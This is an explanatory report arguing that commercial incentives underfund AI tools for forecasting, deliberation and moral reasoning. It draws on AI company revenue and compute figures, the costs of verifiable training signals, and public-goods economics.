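# Why commercial incentives underfund AI tools for forecasting, deliberation and moral reasoning

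## Which AI tools are meant, and what it means to call them underfunded

AI companies earn most of their money from coding agents, workplace software and consumer assistants. The same technology can help people judge what is true, foresee events, settle disagreements and think through moral questions. A small group of researchers and philanthropic funders argues that commercial incentives underfund tools for these purposes. Many of them took up the question because they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI, but the tools also have more ordinary uses in ministries, companies and town halls.

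### Four examples

A forecast of national emissions ten years from now gives a finance ministry little help in deciding whether to adopt a carbon tax. A conditional forecast estimates an outcome on the assumption that a stated action or event occurs. With forecasts of emissions with and without the tax, the ministry can compare the two, and the difference bears directly on its decision. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools that the philanthropic funder (formerly Open Philanthropy) closed to new applicants in February 2026, uses a carbon tax to make this point. By contrast, a rise in a candidate's chances from 45% to 60% has no clear policy implication for most people.

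A deliberation tool is software that helps a group exchange reasons, find common ground or reach a collective judgement. In a town whose residents disagree about a bypass, for example, it could collect each resident's view in writing, draft a statement that most of them might sign, gather their objections and draft again. Automated negotiation is closely related. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi imagines systems that simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and try out a vast number of agreements before proposing one.

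Moral reasoning calls for a different kind of tool. Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (2024) describes an AI system that has access to extensive information about a user's views and searches them for contradictions, or for places where the user holds different arguments to different standards. For example, someone might believe that distance makes no difference to the duty to save a life, and also that she owes nothing to famine victims abroad. The tool would show her the two beliefs together, and she would have to give up or qualify one of them. Training a chatbot to refuse cruel requests is a separate project, because it changes the chatbot's behavior without changing the user's thinking.

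The last example is a government that must choose between two strategies. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that has published much of the work in this area, outlines software that people could build to help. An official would type in a situation and a proposed intervention. The software would fill in the detail, identify the main actors and simulate events step by step. AI models would choose each actor's actions, and a "game master" model would determine how those actions interact. After hundreds of runs, the official would see how likely each outcome looks and where small changes affected the result. The main difficulty, which Forethought acknowledges, is that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, so people may mistake a coherent story for an accurate one.

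The carbon-tax forecaster is an epistemic application, an AI tool whose main purpose is to help people form accurate beliefs. Fact-checkers, argument analysers and the tool that looks for moral contradictions are also epistemic applications. The scenario planner is a strategic application, which helps people choose and coordinate plans. Tools for policy analysis and negotiation support are also strategic. Deliberation tools can be either, since a group may want to find out what it thinks or to agree on what to do.

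A general chatbot can attempt all four tasks, but they are not its main purpose, since it also writes code and plans holidays. Money spent on it therefore does not count as funding for epistemic applications. A model that predicts share prices does meet the definition, but nobody thinks the finance industry underfunds it. Qureshi expects companies to build forecasters for trading without encouragement, but sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things or to build sophisticated tools for reasoning about ethics. The complaint about underfunding therefore applies to only part of the category.

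### Three meanings of "underfunded"

People who call these tools underfunded may mean that the tools get less money than other AI products, that they get less than their value justifies, or that they will arrive too late. These claims need different evidence, and any one can be true while the others are false.

The budget claim is that the tools get less money than coding agents or consumer products. Qureshi calls the few existing projects "a drop in the ocean" beside the billions that go into more capable AI agents. Supporting the claim requires two totals that count the same kind of spending over the same period, though rough totals are enough when the gap is this wide. But a small budget doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. Hospitals spend far less on thermometers than on scanners and still have enough thermometers. Epistemic tools may also need little money, since many of them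 run on general models that others have already paid to develop. A small budget is evidence only of neglect, while Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, looks for problems that are also big and solvable, because an extra person does most good there.

The value claim is that the tools get less funding than their worth to society warrants. It depends on how much better off everyone would be if the next million dollars paid for, say, a public forecasting service, and whether the money would do more good there than elsewhere. The size of the coding budget is irrelevant to this claim. Supporting it would require evidence that people make better decisions with the tool than without it, an estimate of what the improvement is worth, and an explanation of why buyers don't already pay for it. The usual explanation is a low capture share, meaning that the maker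 receives only a small fraction of the tool's total value as revenue. In a note to the profile, 80,000 Hours says that the social benefit of some of these technologies "might outstrip" what consumers will pay for. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the note gives no estimate.

Whether a tool is underfunded also depends on the harm it could do. Forethought warns that tools for strategic awareness could help unsavoury actors as much as society at large, or more, and that users who trust the outputs too readily could make worse decisions than before. It guesses that the overall effect is positive, but says this judgement is worth revisiting. If a particular tool does more harm than good, the right amount to spend on it could be nothing, even if its budget is far smaller than a coding agent's.

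The timing claim is that the tools will arrive later than people need them. This can be true even if the market eventually spends the right amount, because the spending may come too late for a particular decision. Assessing the claim requires estimates of when general AI progress will make a tool possible, when someone would deploy it without extra funding, how much sooner extra funding would get it deployed, and when the decision must be made. Qureshi uses the COVID-19 vaccine as an example. Researchers had proven the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines reached the public only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The case shows that a technology can go unused for years, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the delay extra funding could have prevented, since nobody could have designed a vaccine against a virus that had not yet appeared.

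### Where the argument comes from

In his January 2024 list of project ideas, Finnveden wanted AI to give advice on hard questions, such as how nations should handle very rapid AI progress. He was already worried about timing, because nobody knew whether AI would become good at such questions before or after it created the problems.

Finnveden added an economic argument in August 2024, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* The essay contrasts AI that is useful for understanding and predicting the world with AI that is useful for building new technologies. Understanding includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. Finnveden named four differences between them. First, builders usually get better feedback from the world. A programmer can run a program today,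 but someone who predicts the effects of a treaty may wait years to check the prediction. Second, builders can more often rely on precise mathematical models. Third, their problems divide more neatly into specialised parts, while understanding draws on messy evidence from many fields. Fourth, their work is less political, so bias does less damage. He acknowledged exceptions to all four. He also suspected, but wasn't confident, that it would be good for understanding to advance ahead of building, since new technologies can cause accidents or be misused.

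The distinction alone does not show where money is short, so Finnveden added two rules for choosing projects. The first is to avoid problems that more computing power will solve anyway. It comes from the "bitter lesson", a maxim in AI research that methods which exploit more computing power end up beating methods which rely on human expertise. The second is to avoid problems that industry already has huge incentives to solve, such as making AI systems into better agents or training them on synthetic data. Finnveden expected these commercial efforts to raise epistemic capabilities significantly. His argument therefore concerns the work that industry will leave undone, and he does not measure how much that is.

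He also discussed why forecasting by human judgement has not "taken off", even though he considers its methods useful. He guesses that the methods help, but not enough for newcomers who use them to outcompete experienced professionals, and that the professions change their habits slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because people already measure AI performance in numbers. A sceptic could say that decision-makers do not buy forecasts because forecasts seldom help them. Low spending is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot show whether forecasting is valuable.

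Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that markets overlook some valuable AI applications and are slow to reach others. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect market forces, to some extent, to produce valuable applications not long after they become viable, and they doubt that outside effort could speed up any important one by decades. But money and talent are flowing into AI because there are more good opportunities than people pursuing them, so at any moment some applications are not yet being developed. Extra effort might speed up the obviously profitable or fashionable ones by only weeks or a few months, but it might speed up those with weaker incentives, or that investors find harder to picture, by many months or even years.

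These ranges are the authors' judgement, not derived from the history of particular products. Their reasoning also applies to every AI application, including coding tools, because all applications are somewhat delayed in a fast-growing industry. The case for treating epistemic and strategic applications differently rests on a further premise, that buyers reward them poorly, which is a form of the value claim. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that a subsidy may displace work the market would have paid for, after which progress gradually returns to its previous course. It suggests that this adjustment could take a year or two and is weaker where commercial incentives are weak.

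Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that getting these tools a few months sooner matters because AI is changing so fast that its capabilities can reach a new level in that time. For most products, such a gain would hardly matter. They are mainly concerned with the order in which capabilities arrive, since a tool that reduces a danger is worth far more if it exists before the AI capability that creates that danger. Qureshi gives the example of systems that verify compliance with agreements. If these came a few months earlier, AI developers might settle safety commitments before building dangerous systems. Finnveden adds that trust takes years to earn, and that people may accept an AI method more readily while they do not yet know which side of a controversy it will favour. These arguments assume rapid change, so a reader who expects AI to advance slowly can accept every other step and still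 conclude that a six-month delay matters little.

Counting the publications that make this case overstates how many people reached it independently. Qureshi says her profile draws extensively on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, and Forethought thanks Finnveden for his input on the design sketches. Even so, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt differ from Qureshi on how many people should work on these applications. They would have perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk (threats of human extinction or permanent collapse) focus on them now, while Qureshi, who sees an immature field with uncertain payoffs, suggests a few hundred people.

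### How to count the money

A funding figure for these tools can mislead in four ways, and each calls for a rule.

Dedicated funding is money given specifically to build, test or deploy epistemic or strategic applications. General spending on AI or AI safety does not count, even if some of it ends up improving an AI forecaster. When a programme covers several areas, each grant has to be checked separately. For example, one rolling call from Coefficient Giving, which a University of Washington research centre advertised in CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), covers programmes and events on biosecurity, effective altruism, forecasting and "AI for epistemics". A grant under this call is dedicated only if it pays for work on an epistemic or strategic application.

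This report lists pledges and payments in separate columns, because funders change their plans. It also separates one-off sums from annual ones, and records a grant of $1 million over two years as $500,000 a year. It distinguishes building a tool from studying the activity that the tool supports. A test of an AI forecaster counts as tool-building, since developers learn from it whether the forecaster works. A study of how human forecasters reason, or a tournament among them, counts as research about forecasting.

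The rules affect what can be concluded from the call for proposals with the carbon-tax example, in which Coefficient Giving announced grants of around $8–10 million. The money was dedicated, but the figure was a pledge, and on 25 February 2026 the funder said it expected to support fewer projects than it had originally announced. The pledge covered a single round of projects lasting from six months to two years, so it was not an annual budget. The call also invited research on how models reason, so the figure does not measure spending on building tools alone.

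There is no agreed total for funding of these tools, partly because funders do not sort their grants this way. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund paid for platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to promote forecasting. It closed on 30 March 2026, and key forecasting grants now go through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, alongside much larger sums for other purposes.

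Such totals are rough even in the neighbouring field of AI safety, where somebody does add them up. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest from 2026, describes its numbers as often best guesses from public information. Some money may be counted twice because one funder gives through another. The compiler does not know the total of Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants in the area. The figure for Longview Philanthropy's expected giving in 2026 comes from doubling six months' growth in a running total on its website.

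Company spending is harder still to isolate. When a developer trains a general model that also becomes better at forecasting, its accounts don't list the cost of that improvement separately. It is also debatable which tools belong in the category. Finnveden leaves tools that automate highly structured literature reviews, such as combining randomised medical trials, off his list of ambitious projects because they are too narrow. These tools would count under a definition based on main purpose, so two careful people could add up the same grants and reach different totals.

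## How revenue and checkable results steer AI development

Company accounts show who pays AI companies and how, but not what it costs to make a model a better forecaster. Those payments affect later models. Customers spend more on some products than on others, and managers forecast which abilities will bring in the most revenue and assign computing power and staff to them. Their teams build or buy training material, the models improve at the chosen tasks, and the improvement attracts more customers. Public records cover sales far better than they cover the decisions about computing power, staff and training material.

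### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public, so its revenue figures are now formal statements to the US securities regulator. It took in $16.95 billion from July to September, according to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026). Four quarters at that level would come to about $68 billion. The last run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reported in the press was over $65 billion at the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*.

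OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still a private company, and most of its figures reach the press through investors. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that its revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* in The Straits Times. OpenAI told investors in September that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), in EconoTimes, reports that the figure was the same at the end of November and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections. These reports supersede a higher figure from late September, annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion, which Mills (2026) attributed to unnamed sources in *Scoop*.

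The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The difference is large, because cloud partners sold 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's fees to those and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, so they were at least a sixth of its $16.3 billion in first-half revenue. Taking a sixth off the third-quarter figure leaves about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

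Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay rather than what they use Claude for, so revenue from coding is hard to isolate. In the first half of 2026, usage-based sales brought in $13.06 billion and subscriptions $3.22 billion, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Together these make up all of its revenue, so none came from advertising. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) put the annual recurring revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion. That figure is old, and it omits programmers' use of Claude through other companies' software, which counts as ordinary model access.

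OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says business customers already provide most of its revenue. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report on an investor presentation. OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 and said in August that they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of its current revenue run rate.

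| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.95 billion (about $68 billion a year) | Company-stated; The National |
| Anthropic run rate, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Press report, not company-stated; Free Press Journal |
| Anthropic usage-based sales, first half of 2026 | $13.06 billion (80%) | Company-stated; 华尔街见闻 |
| Anthropic subscriptions, first half of 2026 | $3.22 billion (20%) | Company-stated; 华尔街见闻 |
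| Claude Code, undated | $2.5 billion a year | Investment research; PitchBook |
| OpenAI revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Anonymous source; The Straits Times |
| OpenAI run rate, September 2026 | About $50 billion | Company to investors, through the press; *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* |
| OpenAI run rate, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report; EconoTimes |
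| OpenAI revenue from businesses | More than half | Company-stated; *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* |
| OpenAI advertising, August 2026 | On course for $1 billion a year | Company-stated; *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* |

Spending per user better shows how much coding matters. In the third quarter of 2026, people on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the same plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. Comparing one group's average with another's heaviest users overstates the typical gap. Still, a ministry with 200 policy analysts at the lower rate would pay Anthropic less than $15,000 a month, while 200 heavy coding users could pay up to $300,000.

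Spending on computing shows how much revenue these companies must find. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from suppliers that do much of the building, so its obligations appear as long contracts. It has committed about $895.4 billion, substantially all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. About $447.5 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's call for forecasting and reasoning tools offered $8–10 million in total. This compares an annual average of contracts with a one-off pledge, but a ratio of about ten thousand to one still strongly supports the budget claim, though not the value claim.

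### From sales to new abilities

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, but most of its customers pay by use and can stop. Managers therefore have to forecast which abilities customers will want when the new machines arrive. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic expects usage-based sales to remain the "substantial majority" of revenue for the foreseeable future. Usage-based pricing favours products that use a lot of computing per customer. A coding agent that writes, tests and rewrites a program for several hours uses far more than a chatbot that answers one question about a treaty, even if the treaty answer matters more.

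Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, or at most 27%. Free access took an estimated $640 million at most, and training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion, or 66%. All of these uses draw on one shared pool, and customers want more computing than it can supply, so any computing assigned to a deliberation tool is unavailable for something else. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing reached $2.08 in the second quarter, so a manager who proposed an unprofitable tool would have to explain the lost sales as well as the cost.

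Staff time raises the same problem. Anthropic earned more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the past year. By that measure, it would forgo more than $33 million a year by assigning five people to build a moral-reasoning tool. This is an average, and five more engineers on Claude Code would probably add much less, but it gives some idea of what a small project with few paying customers competes against.

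These accounts do not prove that revenue decides what Anthropic trains its models to do. About two-thirds of its computing serves no outside customer, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides that computing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Managers could use that freedom to fund tools that lose money. The argument that they mostly follow expected revenue rests on the size of the company's contracts, which it can meet only if sales keep growing.

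The next step is to obtain training material, which for an agent often means a training environment, a simulated workplace where the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. One environment might contain a software project and its tests, and another a mock online shop where the agent must process a refund. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how much it spends on environments for coding, office work, forecasting or anything else. Such a breakdown would be the most direct test of the claim that revenue steers training.

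The history of Claude fits the claim, but Anthropic chose to focus on coding before it had much revenue. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that this early focus on training for coding drew a steady stream of enterprise customers. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023, so existing sales can hardly have dictated the choice. The company was betting on revenue it hoped to earn, and it grew quickly once the bet succeeded. It reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

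Coding ability is also useful inside an AI company. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. The company would therefore have a reason to improve Claude's coding even if customers lost interest. A good forecasting model could also help an AI company, for instance in planning its purchases of computing power, but it would not write the code for its successor.

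Revenue steers AI development towards customers with large budgets, and some of those customers pay for judgement as well as code. OpenAI, for example, has begun to sell a version of ChatGPT for investment banks and equity researchers, which drafts financial models, research notes and presentations. A tool that does this analytical work well might need many of the same abilities as one that assesses a carbon tax.

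### How verifiable rewards work

Revenue explains why a company wants its model to have an ability, but training also requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. One way is a verifiable reward, which is a training signal that comes from an automatic check. In coding, the check can be a set of tests that a program must pass. The model attempts a problem many times, the tests run on each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that pass more likely.

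One common training method compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose the model writes eight patches for the same fault, and three pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.375. Each successful patch gets a signal of +0.625, and each failed patch gets −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Trainers therefore need many problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and a check that can run thousands of times without a person present.

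Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* attributes the quality of coding agents partly to how easily their results can be checked. Forethought expects the lack of such checks to matter little at first for other tools, because a general model already makes sensible judgements. Making a tool excellent is harder, because developers need to know which of two good answers is better. They can ask people to decide, but Forethought expects this to become a disproportionately large expense as AI takes over the rest of the development work.

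Automatic checks and revenue strengthen each other. If a company can measure progress on a task, it can predict more confidently what another month of training will achieve, and therefore what customers will pay for the result. It can then spend the revenue on more training environments, which make the next improvement cheaper. Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to concentrate on tasks that are easy to measure and clearly important economically.

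Revenue and checkable results do not always go together. Research notes for banks are valuable but hard to score automatically, and OpenAI sells a product that writes them anyway. A company with rich customers can make up for the weak training signal by hiring experts as graders. Forecasts of disease outbreaks are fairly easy to score, but a good training signal cannot create customers, and the people who would benefit most from the forecasts may pay nothing.

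### What one training signal costs

The costs in this table are illustrative assumptions, not market prices. They are based on rates of $20 an hour for members of the public and $100 an hour for specialists, and exclude the cost of running the model.

| Result | How a developer could check it | Cost of one signal | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Run the tests | $0.05 | Minutes | Tests can miss faults |
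| Three-month forecast | Compare the probability with the outcome | $5 | Three months | One outcome is weak evidence about a probability |
| Ten-year forecast | Compare the probability with the outcome | $5 | Ten years | The model will be obsolete by then |
| Deliberation outcome | Survey 100 people who each spend an hour | $2,000 | Days for agreement, years for consequences | People can agree on a bad decision |
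| Moral argument | Three specialists grade it for an hour each | $300 | Days | Specialists disagree, and no later event settles the matter |

On these assumptions, $1 million pays for 20 million test runs of code, 200,000 forecasting questions, about 3,300 graded moral arguments or 500 deliberations. Different wages would change the totals, but the money would still buy far more code tests than any of the others.

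A single forecast is easy to check, but the result reveals little about the forecaster's skill. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a kind of event happens 60% of the time, a forecaster who says 60% is accurate and one who says 70% is overconfident. Yet when the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score, 0.09 against 0.16. When it does not happen, the overconfident forecaster scores 0.49 and the accurate one 0.36. Over many questions, the accurate forecaster's average score is better by only 0.01, while the difference on a single question typically varies by about 0.1. It takes roughly 380 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for distinguishing a real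 difference from luck. Forecasters can't rerun an election or a harvest to get more data, as a programmer can immediately rerun a test.

Developers can avoid the three-month wait by asking a model about past events, but they must make sure that it was not trained on the answers. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a strict cut-off date. Developers also need plenty of questions, and Coefficient Giving notes that public forecasting platforms offer a fairly limited set, many of which have already resolved. It hopes that automatically generated questions will help. If these methods work, training signals for three-month forecasting will be much closer in cost to those for coding than to those for moral reasoning.

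Past events are less useful for training and testing forecasts ten years ahead. A model trained only on text from 2015 or earlier could predict events in 2025, but it would have less text to learn from, and there are few separate decades on which to test it. Events in the same decade also share causes. A model that failed to foresee the pandemic of 2020 would make related mistakes about travel, employment, school attendance and public debt, so a thousand questions on these topics would provide far less evidence of its accuracy than a thousand independent ones.

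Conditional forecasts are also hard to check fully, however long developers wait. If a government adopts a carbon tax, developers can eventually check the forecast of emissions with the tax, but they can never observe what emissions would have been without it. Economists estimate the tax's effect from experiments or comparisons between similar places, which takes more work than looking up a result and leaves room for dispute.

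Developers can quickly measure whether people in a deliberation moved towards agreement, felt that the process was fair or would sign the final statement. They could train a model to raise those scores, but a vague statement that offends nobody might score higher than a precise one that would solve the problem. To learn whether a town made a good decision about a bypass, for example, developers would need to wait until the road was built and then guess what would have happened without it. Simulated participants would cut the cost of running deliberations to almost nothing, but developers would then have to check whether they behave like the town's residents.

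Some parts of moral reasoning are easy to check. Software can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether the factual claims are true, or whether a model gives the same verdict when irrelevant details change. These tests cannot show whether the moral premises are right. Developers could reward arguments that people find helpful, but Forethought warns that this could train a model to be persuasive instead of accurate, because people are poor judges of whether a clarification has clarified anything. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user, is a related risk. Paying for more graders would not remove these risks.

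### An illustrative budget

An example with invented numbers shows how revenue and training costs affect the way a company divides its budget. The company has 100 units of computing to divide between a coding agent and a policy-analysis tool. The coding agent earns 10√x million dollars a year if it gets x units, and the policy tool earns √y million if it gets y units. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so four times as much computing brings in only twice the revenue.

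The company earns the most when one more unit of computing would add the same revenue whether it went to the coding agent (x) or the policy tool (y). This requires 10/(2√x) = 1/(2√y), so x must be 100 times y. The coding agent gets about 99 units and the policy tool gets about 1. The coding agent earns ten times as much as the policy tool from the same amount of computing, but it receives a hundred times as much computing. A moderate difference in revenue can therefore produce a very unequal budget, even if no one at the company thinks policy analysis is worthless.

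Suppose the company captures half the value of its coding agent but only 5% of the value of its policy tool, because most of the benefit of a better policy goes to people who never buy the tool. The total value to society is then 20√x million dollars from the coding agent and 20√y million from the policy tool. An even split would produce the most value, $283 million. The company's preferred split produces $219 million, 23% less.

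The cost of training signals also affects how the company divides its computing. Suppose that signals for policy analysis are so expensive that each unit of computing does only a quarter as much useful training. The company would cut the policy tool's allocation to about a quarter of a unit. The best split for society would then be 80 units for coding and 20 for policy analysis, which would produce $224 million of value. The company's split would produce $205 million, or 8% less.

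In the example, the company spends too little because its capture share is low. Expensive training signals also reduce its spending, but a funder with no interest in profit would have to pay for them too, so the difficulty of checking a task is not evidence that the market underfunds it. Cheaper signals, perhaps from a public collection of forecasting questions or expert judgements, would make the policy tool more valuable, so more would be lost by neglecting it.

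The answer would be different under other assumptions. Without diminishing returns, the company would put all its computing into coding. If the policy tool needed only a small team and an existing general model, one unit might be enough. Anthropic also sells access to its models, so another company or a charity can build a policy tool without waiting for Anthropic to assign staff. In that case, Anthropic's internal budget would affect the tool mainly through the abilities of the underlying model.

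### What people use chatbots for

Revenue figures show what people pay for, but millions of people also use chatbots to find things out and to decide what to do. If companies compete for these users, they may already be investing in better judgement. The largest studies of usage come from the companies themselves, because only they have the chat records.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by economists from OpenAI and universities, used automated classifiers to analyze about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, excluding business accounts. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of messages by the end of the period. Seeking information and writing accounted for about 24% each, computer programming for about 4%, and relationships and personal reflection, the topic closest to moral reasoning, for about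 2%. In a separate classification by purpose, users sought information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found a different pattern among Claude's users. Anthropic used automated classifiers to match one million conversations from its Free and Pro plans to a US government list of occupational tasks, and about 36% involved computing or mathematics, mostly coding. The share was 44% among a million records from businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. In 77% of those million records, the business delegated a task instead of working through it with the model. The two companies used different categories and studied different customers, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Both studies are more than a year old, and coding agents have spread rapidly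 since.

The ChatGPT results are the best evidence against a simple version of the complaint about commercial incentives. People ask ChatGPT for information and advice far more often than they ask it for code, and a company that gave obviously bad answers would lose users to competitors. Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to reduce invented facts and sources without outside help. It is more concerned about subtle errors and biases that do not affect sales.

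But a large share of messages does not imply a large share of revenue or training. More than nine in ten weekly ChatGPT users pay nothing. Their questions still have commercial value, since free users may later subscribe and OpenAI now sells advertising. Anthropic counts the cost of free access as a sales and marketing expense. The estimate of up to $640 million for six months is far larger than any philanthropic pledge for epistemic tools mentioned so far. Free access helps an unknown number of people understand a contract or a diagnosis, but its commercial purpose is to win customers, so the company has reason to judge the expense by how many people return and subscribe.

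The studies also counted requests without measuring outcomes, so they cannot show whether a person who asked about a mortgage chose a better one, or whether a voter who asked about a policy understood it better afterwards. Researchers could find out by assigning similar people to make the same decision with or without the chatbot and comparing how well they did. A company that paid for such trials and trained its models on the results would be investing in better judgement. A company that only recorded how often people asked for advice would learn that they wanted it, but could not tell whether it was any good.

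## Why sellers capture little of the value of better public judgement

The illustrative budget assumed that the company captured half the value of its coding agent but only 5% of the value of its policy tool, and the result depended on both figures. Economic theory gives several reasons to expect such a gap, though nobody appears to have measured it for AI tools.

### When a firm builds a tool

A project costs C and is worth V to society, counting everyone it helps or harms. Its maker receives sV, where s is the capture share. Society gains if V exceeds C, but a firm that wants a profit invests only if sV exceeds C. Such firms will therefore not build some projects that would benefit society.

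Suppose a coding agent costs $10 million to develop and saves its customers $30 million of programmers' time. The customers can see these savings and pay $15 million for the agent, so the capture share is 50%. The firm makes a profit of $5 million, and society gains $20 million.

Suppose a firm could spend $10 million to forecast the flood damage under two plans for a river barrier. The worse plan would cost the country an extra $2 billion, and the forecast has a 5% chance of preventing that mistake, so its expected value is $100 million. The planning agency will pay only $5 million, so the firm would capture 5% of that value. The firm would lose $5 million, so it does not make the forecast, and the country forgoes an expected net gain of $90 million.

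Capturing only a small share of a product's value does not always deter a firm. A firm that sells a consumer service for answering factual questions might also capture just 5% of the service's value, but if that value is $1 billion, the firm takes in $50 million.

| Illustrative project | Cost (C) | Value (V) | Capture share (s) | Revenue (sV) | Does a firm build it? | Net gain to society if built |
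|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | $10 million | $30 million | 50% | $15 million | Yes | $20 million |
| Flood forecast | $10 million | $100 million | 5% | $5 million | No | $90 million |
| Question-answering service | $10 million | $1 billion | 5% | $50 million | Yes | $990 million |

A sceptic may dispute the forecast's value, V, rather than the share of it that the seller captures, s. If the flood forecast has a 0.4% chance of preventing the mistake, it is worth $8 million, which is less than it costs, and the firm is right not to produce it. A low capture share therefore doesn't establish underfunding without evidence that somebody would act on the forecast.

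### Why the people who benefit do not pay

In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), the economist Paul Samuelson analysed goods that one person can use without leaving less for others. A loaf of bread is worth baking if one buyer values it at more than its cost, but a shared good is worth producing if the total its users would pay exceeds its cost. Samuelson pointed out that markets have trouble revealing this total, because each user does better by understating how much they value the good and letting the others pay.

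Suppose the flood forecast is useful to 100 towns, each of which would gain $1 million from it. If they split the $10 million cost equally, each would be $900,000 better off. But once the forecast is public, a town can read it without paying its $100,000 share. If enough towns refuse to pay, nobody makes the forecast. The towns could solve this with a binding agreement, or a national government could tax them all and buy the forecast. Samuelson's argument therefore explains why a firm cannot collect the full value from the towns, but not why a government would fail to pay, at least when the benefits stay inside one country.

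The firm could instead keep the forecast secret and sell it to subscribers. Suppose 20 of the towns are on the river and value it at $3 million each, while the other 80 value it at $500,000 each. The total is still $100 million. At a price of $3 million, the firm earns $60 million from the river towns. At $500,000, it could sell to all 100 towns but would earn only $50 million, so it picks the higher price. The other 80 towns go without a forecast worth $40 million to them in total, although sending them a copy would cost almost nothing. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes this conflict in general terms. The more successfully an owner charges for information, the less people use it, so once information exists, everyone should have it free apart from the cost of sending it. But then nobody has a financial reason to produce it.

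In practice, the seller probably couldn't keep the information secret. A single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by copying the information at little or no cost, and using it productively reveals at least part of it. The problem is especially bad for public decisions because a government has to explain to voters why it chose, for example, one flood barrier over another, while a company that buys a forecast of its rivals' prices can act on it without telling anyone.

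Legal protection helps only partly. Arrow imagined researchers who discover, after elaborate tests, that a metal resists high heat. To collect the full value of their discovery, they would have to charge everyone who used the metal for that reason and any inventor who then tested chemically related metals. Similarly, if a developer spends heavily to learn which training questions make a model a better forecaster, competitors may be able to repeat the work from the general finding alone, which employees can take with them when they change jobs.

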